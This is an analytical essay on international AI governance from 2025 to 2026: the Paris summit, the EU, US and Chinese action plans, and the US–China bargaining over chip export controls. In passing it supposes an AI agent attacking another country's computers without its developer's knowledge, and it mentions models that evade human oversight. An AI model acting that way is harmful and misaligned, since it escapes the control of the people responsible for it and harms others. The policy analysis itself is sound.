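But Britain did not act quite like a country copying the United States. It joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI, so it is very unlikely to have shared the reported American objection to environmental language. It also backed a statement on cybersecurity. Within days of the summit, CSIS notes, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its complaint that the Statement covered security too little. The government probably had a real but mild objection to the text and decided that signing was not worth a disagreement with Washington. If so, Britain's decision not to sign followed a change in American policy at least as much as a change in its own, though the evidence is too thin to be sure.

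### Why China signed

China's foreign ministry said that signing the Statement showed its "positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025)). The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had received recognition at the summit. He said that the Statement lists the 2025 World AI Conference in China as a milestone, which is true, and that China's work on a UN resolution about helping countries to develop AI had been praised at the summit. In the Statement, the signatories acknowledge the General Assembly's resolutions only in general terms and do not praise China.

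The Paris text still suited China better than the Seoul statement, which China had not signed. China wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, and the Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel. They also put help for developing countries near the top of the text and, unlike the ministers at Seoul, did not ask anyone to share test data through safety institutes. This lends some support to the idea that the Seoul text itself had kept China from signing.

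China still objected to export controls. When a reporter asked about Vance's criticism of "authoritarian regimes", Guo said that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology. The Statement did not address this complaint because it covers only civil uses of AI, but China signed it anyway, as it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Relations at the summit were cool. Worldcrunch reported that Vance left the room at the official dinner on 10 February just before China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak.

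### The money announced in Paris

Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. RUSI describes this as private investment, and little if any of it was new spending by the French state. The United Arab Emirates was to provide between €30 billion and €50 billion for a very large data-centre campus, and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, another €20 billion. Together they made up between 46 and 64 per cent of the total. By comparison, the €5 billion a year of public money that the AI Commission had recommended in 2024 would have come to €25 billion over five years.

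France was promoting its independence in AI with money and chips that came largely from abroad. The Diffusion rule, then due to apply from May, could have affected the Emirati campus. Because the Emirates were in the capped group, an Emirati company would have needed an American licence, or American approval as a trusted operator, to fill a data centre in France with Nvidia's best chips, while a French company on the same site would have needed neither.

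The French pledges clearly "accompanied" the summit. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which according to CSIS made consensus harder but helped attract investment. Macron also offered investors nuclear electricity in his speech at the Grand Palais. He told them that in France "we just 'plug baby, plug!'", a joke about Trump's promise to "drill, baby, drill" for oil.

Stargate is more likely to have influenced how Macron presented the French investments than the deals themselves. He described the French total as the equivalent of Stargate for a smaller country. But a deal for a data-centre campus takes longer to prepare than the three weeks between the two announcements, and France had been seeking this kind of investment since well before Stargate.

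The next day, soon after Vance finished speaking, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI. She said that the AI race was "far from over" and, according to CSIS, that leadership was still "up for grabs". InvestAI was meant to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for about four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most advanced models.

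At most a quarter of the €200 billion to be "mobilised" was public money. According to CSIS, more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion through a separate initiative, and the Commission would add €50 billion. EPC puts the public share at €58 billion, but with the same private pledges that would make €208 billion, so €50 billion fits the official total better.

Even that quarter was not all new money. The Commission said that its initial contribution would come from existing EU programmes, such as Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe. It hoped that member states would add more. The new public money firmly committed on 11 February was therefore far below €50 billion, and the Commission did not specify the amount in its announcement. Reusing existing budgets makes it easier to announce a large programme on a convenient date.

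InvestAI also counts as "accompanied", more clearly than the French pledges do, because it was a public programme that the Commission launched at the summit itself. The Commission had endorsed the Paris Statement on behalf of the EU, and von der Leyen could present the two together without contradiction.

The summit raised some money for the cooperative side of the Statement. The public-interest platform became a foundation called Current AI, which started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies. The Commission's planned share of InvestAI was more than a hundred times that amount. The Élysée's release lists nine countries as founding members of Current AI, including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

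## April to August 2025: the EU, US and Chinese action plans

Within six months of the Paris summit, the European Union, the United States and China had each published an action plan for AI. The European Commission adopted its AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025, the White House released "Winning the Race" on 23 July, and China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July. These plans cover research, industry, safety and diplomacy together, so they are a better place to look for the declarations' influence on national policy than a rule about chip speeds, which has no obvious room for it.

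None of the three plans has legal force of its own. The EU plan lists what the Commission intends to propose or fund, the White House calls its plan a set of policy recommendations, and China addressed its plan to "all parties". Their effect depends on later laws, budgets and orders.

### The EU plan

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) aims to make the EU "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". It repeats von der Leyen's line from Paris that the race is "far from over", and sets out work in five areas: computing power, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules.

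The most concrete promises are about computing power. The EU already had a network of AI factories, which combine a public supercomputer with data, training and technical help for companies. The Commission announced these in January 2024, more than a year before the Paris summit, and by April 2025 there were plans for 13. The best equipped have up to 25,000 advanced processors. A gigafactory would have more than 100,000, which the Commission considers necessary for training the next generation of frontier models and for moving towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across many kinds of task).

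The gigafactories are the clearest link between any of the three plans and a summit. Von der Leyen had launched InvestAI in Paris with €20 billion for about four of them. The Commission raised the number to as many as five in its plan and invited companies to express interest the day it published the plan. It had already announced gigafactories shortly before the summit in its Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy, and it presented InvestAI as following that strategy's priorities. The summit gave the Commission an audience for something it was going to do anyway. The link is also to von der Leyen's speech rather than to the Paris Statement, which the Commission had endorsed in February but left out of the plan.

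Most of the promises in the other areas were to write further strategies. The Commission planned "data labs" to pool data for AI developers, an AI Skills Academy, and easier routes into Europe for foreign researchers. It also planned a law to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits that often take more than four years. Only 13.5 per cent of EU companies used AI in 2024. The strategy meant to raise that share, the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), came out on 8 October, about a week late.

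An American export control, the AI Diffusion rule, seems to have influenced the plan more than any summit declaration did. The Commission cites "the latest geopolitical developments" to explain why Europe needs secure supplies of chips. A footnote there refers to a joint statement by Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the two commissioners who had objected to the rule in January. If this is the statement in which they objected, as the context suggests, the rule helped persuade the EU to design more of its own AI chips.

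The plan's safety content consists largely of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission defended the law in the plan and called the safety of European AI a selling point. It also promised a help desk for companies struggling to comply, and asked businesses which rules were causing trouble so that it could consider simplifying them. It wrote that the EU should gain experience with its existing rules before considering any new AI legislation.

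The Commission later proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The proposal follows more naturally from the questions the Commission was asking businesses in April 2025 than from the summits, where governments had never asked one another to postpone a law.

### What happened to the gigafactories

The Commission had scheduled the official call for gigafactory bids for the last quarter of 2025, but the call came out on 30 July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. The original date was probably never realistic, because the EU only adopted the regulation allowing it to support gigafactories at the beginning of 2026.

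The call is for up to seven sites, three with at least 100,000 AI processors each and four with at least 75,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The last four could be smaller than the gigafactories the Commission described in April 2025. Seven sites of the minimum size would still have 600,000 processors in total, compared with a little over 500,000 for five sites under the original plan.

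Only about €2 billion of the headline €30 billion is a firm public commitment. DW (2026) reports that €20 billion is to come from private investors and €10 billion from the EU and its member states. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion of the public share, and another €4 billion depends on its budget for the years after 2027. Participating countries must at least match each sum.

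The EU will promise to buy computing time once a site is running, up to 17 per cent of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure. If that infrastructure cost €3 billion, for example, the EU could commit at most €510 million. It will not pay towards construction, so the companies will have to finance that themselves, but a guaranteed customer makes it easier for them to borrow.

Bidders originally had until 12 November 2026, and EuroHPC was to choose the winners by early 2027, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. EuroHPC extended the deadline a week before it fell, and the new dates in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) are 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Almost 22 months after von der Leyen spoke in Paris, the EU had not chosen any sites, although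 the Commission wants the gigafactories operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Governments and companies have shown interest in building AI gigafactories. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states have joined the joint purchase. In November, Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three other firms announced a bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

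The older AI factories have made faster progress. A year after the plan there were 19 of them, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. They are smaller and easier to build, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it does show that a launch at a summit did not guarantee fast progress.

### The US plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, three of his senior officials compare AI to the space race and write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The plan groups its recommendations under three "pillars".

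The first pillar is faster innovation, largely through fewer rules. Federal agencies are to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI funds. They are also to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden. The White House encourages developers to publish their models for anyone to download, partly because American models might then become the standard elsewhere.

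The second pillar, infrastructure, includes faster permits for data centres and chip factories, federal land to build them on, and more electricity. The plan keeps the subsidies for chipmakers that Trump inherited but removes conditions that his officials considered unnecessary.

The third pillar, "international diplomacy and security", contains most of the material relevant to the summits. It covers exports of American AI, controls on exports to rivals, and the administration's complaints about international organisations.

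*AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, 2025) notes that many of the US plan's deregulatory recommendations have no clear timeline or funding. This makes the plan weaker than the tone of its introduction suggests, though the White House could carry out much of it without Congress.

### Chips to withhold and chips to sell

The White House recommended three ways to tighten chip controls. Officials would look into using features on AI chips to check which country the chips are in, which would make smuggling harder. They would also monitor where chips were being diverted and inspect more buyers in those places. The Commerce Department would write new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies already restricted the main machines but left many of the parts unrestricted.

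The third proposal and the treatment of allies both continue the policy behind Biden's December 2024 controls. If allies sell China what American companies cannot, the plan recommends using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad. Trump's officials had dropped the AI Diffusion rule ten weeks earlier, but they had largely adopted the Biden administration's approach to chipmaking equipment. They did not propose a lower limit on the speed of chips sold to China, and at the time they were negotiating with Beijing over sales of Nvidia's H20.

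The plan departs from Biden's policy more clearly on exports to everyone else. It describes a programme in which the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to offer complete packages of chips, models, software and standards, and other federal agencies would help them make deals with foreign buyers who met American security requirements. On 23 July Trump also signed an order called "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", which appears with two others of that date in the White House's *AI Action Plan*.

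The White House offered this technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The 15 Bletchley signatories that the Diffusion rule would have capped were now potential customers. Signing the declaration affected neither the cap nor the new offer, since both administrations chose partners by how well they served American security and industry.

Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* observes that the US plan treats other countries largely as customers or obstacles. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Cameron Kerry argues that it "adds fuel to the sovereign AI fire", giving other countries another reason to want AI they control. The EU already wanted this by April. But its independence is limited, because the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware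 for the gigafactories. Open Future also points out that the sites may depend at first on large foreign cloud companies as customers. Europe could end up with the sort of American-equipped data centres that the White House wanted to sell.

### Trump's break with international bodies

Trump's officials criticised many organisations that had proposed rules or strategies for AI, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. They complained of "burdensome regulations", vague codes of conduct that promoted foreign cultural agendas, and Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American diplomats were to argue for approaches that promoted innovation and countered "authoritarian influence".

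In his October 2024 memorandum, Biden told diplomats to build on work by several of these bodies, but he did not list the summit declarations. Nine months later, Trump's officials complained about the bodies' work. They did not mention the AI summits, and apparently did not think them worth attacking.

America's AI Action Plan mentions the Paris summit only as the place where Vance had warned against onerous regulation, but some of its recommendations directly contradict the Paris Statement. The statement's signatories had promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, whereas the plan recommends removing references to misinformation from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. The signatories had also made sustainable AI a priority, but the plan recommends removing the guide's references to climate change and promises to reject "radical climate dogma" when building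 data centres.

This was probably not a response to the Statement. The administration had set its AI policy in January, and both its refusal to sign in Paris and its July recommendations follow from that policy. The White House did share one of the signatories' aims. It proposed a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs, as the signatories had wanted observatories to do.

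### China's plan and its two authors

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) has 13 points, most of them about development. These include building data centres and clean power, sharing data across borders, supporting open-source software, and using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Several are about helping developing countries, for example through joint laboratories and training. China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, as it had since at least the Geneva talks of May 2024.

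One point in China's plan deals with safety, in more detail than anything in the Paris Statement. It calls for countries to assess risks promptly, manage AI systems by level of risk, test them, share information about threats, and prepare for emergencies. It also covers research to make AI easier to interpret. But China proposed no thresholds and did not mention biological weapons or models that evade human oversight, two of the dangers ministers had named at Seoul.

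The plan is milder about American policy than Xi's initiative of October 2023, which was plainly aimed at the chip controls. It asks countries only to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to allow the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources. China concedes with the word "non-sensitive" that a country may reasonably withhold some technology, which is also the United States' defense of its chip controls. China may have chosen gentler language to get other countries to accept the text.

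The plan's authorship is unclear. According to China's foreign ministry, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published it. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a commentary on the website of the state-owned China Daily, describes it as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the official text lists no partners and has no signatures. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) reports that the premier, Li Qiang, announced it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records it as an act of the central government.

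The plan is both a conference document and an instrument of Chinese influence. Developing countries can welcome a conference's proposals more easily than they can endorse Chinese foreign policy, while China gets to host and set the agenda. A Center for Global AI Innovative Governance was also launched at the opening ceremony. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes the center as rooted in China's own experience of governing AI.

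The influence is easiest to see in the second point, that countries should find uses for "AI Plus", the name of China's domestic policy of spreading AI through its economy. The government soon followed the Shanghai plan with a domestic "AI Plus" plan. The Shanghai plan had made a Chinese industrial policy a shared aim of the world's governments, at least on paper. The domestic plan is more clearly competitive, because a country that uses AI across its industries strengthens its own position whatever other countries do.

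China also proposed, and later founded, a world AI cooperation organisation that the action plan does not mention. A new organisation fits a little awkwardly with the plan's leading role for the UN, unless China meant it to do practical work that the UN would not. It was clearer who was in charge by the July 2026 conference. China's economic planning agency and other government departments issued a further plan there for international cooperation on AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

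### The three-day gap

Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, which set a deadline of 22 July. The White House released the plan on 23 July at a Washington event hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum and the All-In podcast, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The Chinese plan followed three days later. This schedule explains the short gap more simply than a Chinese reply to the American plan would.

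The Shanghai conference was also planned well in advance. The Paris Statement named the 2025 World AI Conference as one of the next milestones, where the signatories would "follow up on our commitments". It gave no day, so it does not prove that the organisers had already chosen 26 July. But moving an international conference to fall three days after the release of an American document would have been very difficult, particularly when nobody outside the White House could be sure that the document would be released on time.

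Even with fixed dates, Chinese officials had time to add a paragraph or rewrite a speech in the three days after the American plan came out. The plans offer little sign of this. The Chinese plan does not mention the United States, the American plan or American export controls. Its main themes, such as help for developing countries and risk-based testing, go back to Xi's 2023 initiative. The American plan discusses Chinese influence on international bodies, but its example is facial recognition standards, and it does not mention Shanghai. A Chinese draft from before 23 July would show whether officials changed anything after reading the American plan.

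The dates of the American and Chinese plans are best classed as unrelated to the summits. The evidence is strongest for the American plan, because an order on record set its deadline, and nearly as strong for the Chinese plan. No deadline is known for the EU plan, which came out 57 days after the Paris summit and is the only one of the three that publicly continues something begun there.

### Traces of the declarations

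None of the three plans cites a summit declaration, although all three cite other sources. The EU plan has 54 footnotes, the US plan has 30, and the Chinese plan names three UN agreements. The lack of a citation doesn't prove that the declarations had no influence, because officials often borrow ideas without acknowledging them. The closest matches between the plans and the summits are therefore worth checking separately.

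| Plan | Mention of a summit | Closest match with a summit | Where the clause probably came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Paris, where von der Leyen launched InvestAI | Gigafactories, announced in Paris but absent from the Statement | The Competitiveness Compass |
| US | Paris, where Vance spoke | Tests of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks, as discussed at Bletchley and Seoul | Biden's policy on testing, which the summits may have encouraged |
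| China | None | Support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI, as in the Paris Statement | The UN's Global Digital Compact |

The match between the Shanghai plan and the Paris Statement is the easiest to explain, because the panel and the dialogue in both documents come from the Global Digital Compact, which both credit. China already supported this policy and did not need the Paris Statement to adopt it. China also recommended low-power chips, as ministers had at Seoul in a statement that China did not sign, but that similarity is a coincidence or close to it.

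The American tests are the best candidate for real influence from the summits. The plan assigns them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name for the AI Safety Institute. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with encouraging governments to set up such institutes, and the United States had joined the testing plan at Bletchley. If they are right, some of the summits' influence survived a change of president and a strong reaction against the previous government's AI policy.

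However, the institute's duties had changed along with its name. It had developed alongside the summits, but part of its job was now to help the United States stay ahead of China. Besides testing American models for dangers such as biological weapons, it was to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. The White House did not mention the international network of safety institutes that Biden's officials had hosted in San Francisco eight months earlier.

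### Does talk of a race weaken regulation?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that competition between governments explains why international agreements on AI amount to "toothless declarations of principle". In Abiri's account, once officials believe they are in a race, they see any rule that slows their own companies as helping the other side. Each government drops safeguards because it expects its rivals to do so, and all of them end up less safe. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and cites the EU plan, and even the Paris Statement, as evidence of how far competitive thinking has spread.

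Abiri argues that giving up safeguards makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation seriously slows innovation, and moving faster makes a country more secure on balance. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so giving up safeguards gains very little time. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. The technology also spreads, so a country that races ahead without safeguards soon faces the same dangerous capabilities held by others.

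The first point is the strongest, and it is also awkward for the designers of chip controls, who want a lead to last. The second has less support, because much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental law, as Abiri acknowledges. Findings about rules on car exhausts, for example, may not apply to rules on AI models.

The American plan fits Abiri's description well. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) notes that the plan treats AI dominance as fundamental to national security, and the White House goes directly from invoking the race to calling for less red tape. In Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, calls the plan "a missed opportunity" because it lacks measures to ensure responsible development.

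A defender of the plan could reply that it contains a good deal of safety work. Besides the tests of frontier models, the White House recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and preparations for AI failures. It also proposed one firm new requirement, more specific than anything in the summit declarations. Federally funded research institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises. That would make it harder to use an AI model's advice to build a biological weapon.

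The reply shows that Abiri's account is too sweeping if it means that racing governments abandon safety altogether. But most of the safety work that survived also helps the United States compete. The White House wanted to understand models better because unpredictable ones are hard to use in defence. It asked companies to cooperate with tests but did not propose to stop them from releasing a model that failed. Even the DNA requirement applies to laboratories and their suppliers rather than AI developers.

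It is also unclear how much of the deregulation came from the race. The White House based part of it on a January 2025 order to cut federal regulation in general, which had nothing to do with AI or China. An administration that disliked regulation would probably have wanted fewer AI rules even without the race, though the race gave it a good argument for cutting them.

The EU and Chinese plans suggest that race language alone does not determine whether a government supports binding AI rules. The Commission used it freely in April 2025 and still defended the AI Act, although its later proposal to delay parts of the law supports Abiri's suspicion that such defences weaken with time. China avoided race language in Shanghai, but its safety proposals were no more binding than anyone else's.

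## April 2025 to November 2026: chip controls traded in US–China talks

Trump and Xi bargained directly over export controls, which the AI summits did not address. After the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, each government suspended some of its newest controls for a year. Busan was a meeting between the leaders of two countries, so it is not direct evidence about the summit declarations. However, it is an example of diplomacy changing a competitive measure, and there was little of that at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

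### The controls of 2025 and their suspension

In April 2025, China introduced export controls on certain rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). That month it also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, to 16 American organisations.

The United States published its own new control on 30 September. Until then, the Entity List had covered only the organisations that BIS named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In 2023, for example, BIS had to list 13 organisations to cover two chip designers and their subsidiaries. The new "Affiliates Rule" extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones. If a listed chipmaker held 60 per cent of a trading company, that company would now need a licence too, even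 if BIS had not listed it.

In October, China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls. This looks like a reply to the American rule, though China may also have wanted something to trade at the coming meeting. Then Trump and Xi met, and the suspensions followed in November. Both governments have since extended them:

| Measure | Introduced | First suspension ran to | Extended to |
|---|---|---|---|
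| US Affiliates Rule | 30 September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | April 2025 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The metals ban in the last row is the one China announced a day after the American controls of December 2024. China's suspension of the ban does not cover exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply the 16 American organisations.

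These suspensions come much closer to meeting the test for "restrained" than anything at an AI summit, if the test is applied to a leaders' meeting instead. Both the earlier measures and the change are on record, and the stated reason is clearer on the Chinese side. China's commerce ministry said it was continuing the suspension for the 16 organisations in order to carry out what the two countries had agreed in trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

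The American notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason and does not mention China. However, the bureau published it on 9 November 2026, the same day that China announced its extension on rare earths, and both governments chose 10 January 2027 as the new end date. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the wider trade truce also ends that day. The two governments are unlikely to have chosen the same end date by chance, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the American extension as part of the truce.

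The effect is more modest. BIS had published the Affiliates Rule only six weeks before suspending it, and China's wider rare-earth controls were even newer. The two governments mostly undid an escalation they had just started and returned to roughly where they had been in September 2025. Neither repealed its rules, so either can bring them back by letting the suspension expire.

### From the H20 to the H200

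The bargaining over chips is harder to classify. In July 2025 the Trump administration was negotiating with Beijing over sales of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to fall just under the American limits. By November 2026, the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was the H200, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

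The H200 has more memory than the H100 and calculates as fast, so its total processing performance, the measure BIS uses, is about 15,800. The H20's is 2,368. With a licence, a Chinese company could therefore buy a chip nearly seven times as fast, by that measure, as the one the two governments bargained over in 2025.

Diplomacy may not explain much of the weakening of the control. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, "were key drivers of the argument for selling chips to China as a strategy". If Nvidia's lobbying persuaded the American government that sales were good policy, China need not have offered anything in return. Nvidia had also opposed the AI Diffusion rule, which the administration dropped without any bargain with Beijing. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips better than the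 H200, so there was evidently a limit to what either Nvidia or Beijing could get.

The permission has also led to few sales. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips were still not reaching China in September 2026. Two months later, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. He had an interest in this explanation because it makes the permission sound harmless. Licence terms or pressure from Beijing on Chinese buyers could also have kept orders down.

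Whatever the reason, an offer of chips that few Chinese companies order gives the United States little leverage in a negotiation. China had more leverage with rare earths, which the United States wanted enough to keep raising the subject. In September 2026, almost a year after Busan, the White House said it was still working with China on supply shortages, "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels".

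### AI at the leaders' meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they discussed limits on AI, but according to Stan, they signed nothing on the subject and no chips shipped afterwards.

The two governments went further in Washington on 24 September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would take place by November, which the newspaper took to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

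An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other without its developer's knowledge. A quick explanation might stop the victim from treating the attack as an act of state. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. The channel also does not limit what either country may build.

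Biden's officials held an AI dialogue with China in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the September talks the two countries' first. Roytburg also noted that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that as the race accelerated, China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. If that is right, Beijing has its own reasons to keep the talks going.

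The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This would be a much broader commitment than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's description of its scope varied, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and later to launching a "major military operation". Using a drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the other two. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

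The meeting lasted about an hour, and the presidents also had to discuss trade, Iran and American farm exports. George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy.

### New chip controls on the way to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the United States announced new chip controls. They took effect on the day of the meeting, Morrison Foerster notes. In 2023, American officials had worried that announcing controls so close to APEC would keep Xi away. In 2026 Xi was hosting APEC, and Trump's officials published the rule as Trump set off.

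The rule mainly concerns renting chips in someone else's data centre, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left Chinese companies free to do in October 2023. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so must get a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or risk losing access to future exports.

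BIS will review these applications case by case, whereas under the 2023 terms it normally refuses licences to ship the fastest chips to China. It also exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The deadline for existing data centres falls after the presidents' next expected meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, so Trump could still offer to soften the rule there.

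Bargaining and domestic pressure are both plausible explanations for the timing. Reuters noted that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings. On the domestic side, Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier, after reports of an affair with a woman who worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed was already under scrutiny over the possible illegal diversion of chips to China, and says it complies with all laws, including American export controls. In AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Koren said the revelations had undermined the case for selling to China and were pushing policy towards tighter controls.

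The scandal cannot be the whole explanation, because officials could hardly have written such a detailed rule in a few days, though it could have affected when they released it. The administration was also openly divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had also led the work on the AI incident channel before the September meeting, so he was in charge of both talking to China about AI and tightening the controls. He apparently saw no conflict between the two.

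John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he wrote in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). This was true of the most advanced chips, but the less advanced H200 was for sale to China. Reactions like Moolenaar's limit what a president can offer Beijing, because a visible concession on chips is likely to draw criticism from the president's own party.

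A Chinese spokesman quickly objected that the curbs "run counter to the common understandings between the two countries", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the curbs.

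On 24 November, eight days after the American announcement, China extended its suspension of the metals ban to January. The suspension was due to expire on 27 November, and China could have hurt American industry in retaliation simply by letting it lapse. A Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times called the extension "continued goodwill and flexibility". China may still retaliate in some other way, but it evidently valued the truce more than an immediate reply.

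### Why the bargains worked

The two governments negotiated at Busan over specific rules that their own officials could suspend, whereas no government had put such a rule on the agenda at Bletchley. A general promise to bridge digital divides contained no rule to suspend, and others had no way to tell whether a government had kept it.

Each side also had something to lose, since the United States wanted rare earths and other metals and China wanted its companies' subsidiaries off the American list. The summit texts included no such exchange. Signing the Bletchley Declaration did not give a country easier access to chips, and the United States faced no visible trade penalty for refusing to sign in Paris.

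The expiry dates on the suspensions may have mattered most. If neither government had acted in November 2026, the Affiliates Rule and the wider rare-earth controls would both have returned, so officials had to meet, decide and publish something. The ministers at Seoul also had a deadline, for their proposals on risk thresholds, but they faced no consequences when they missed it.

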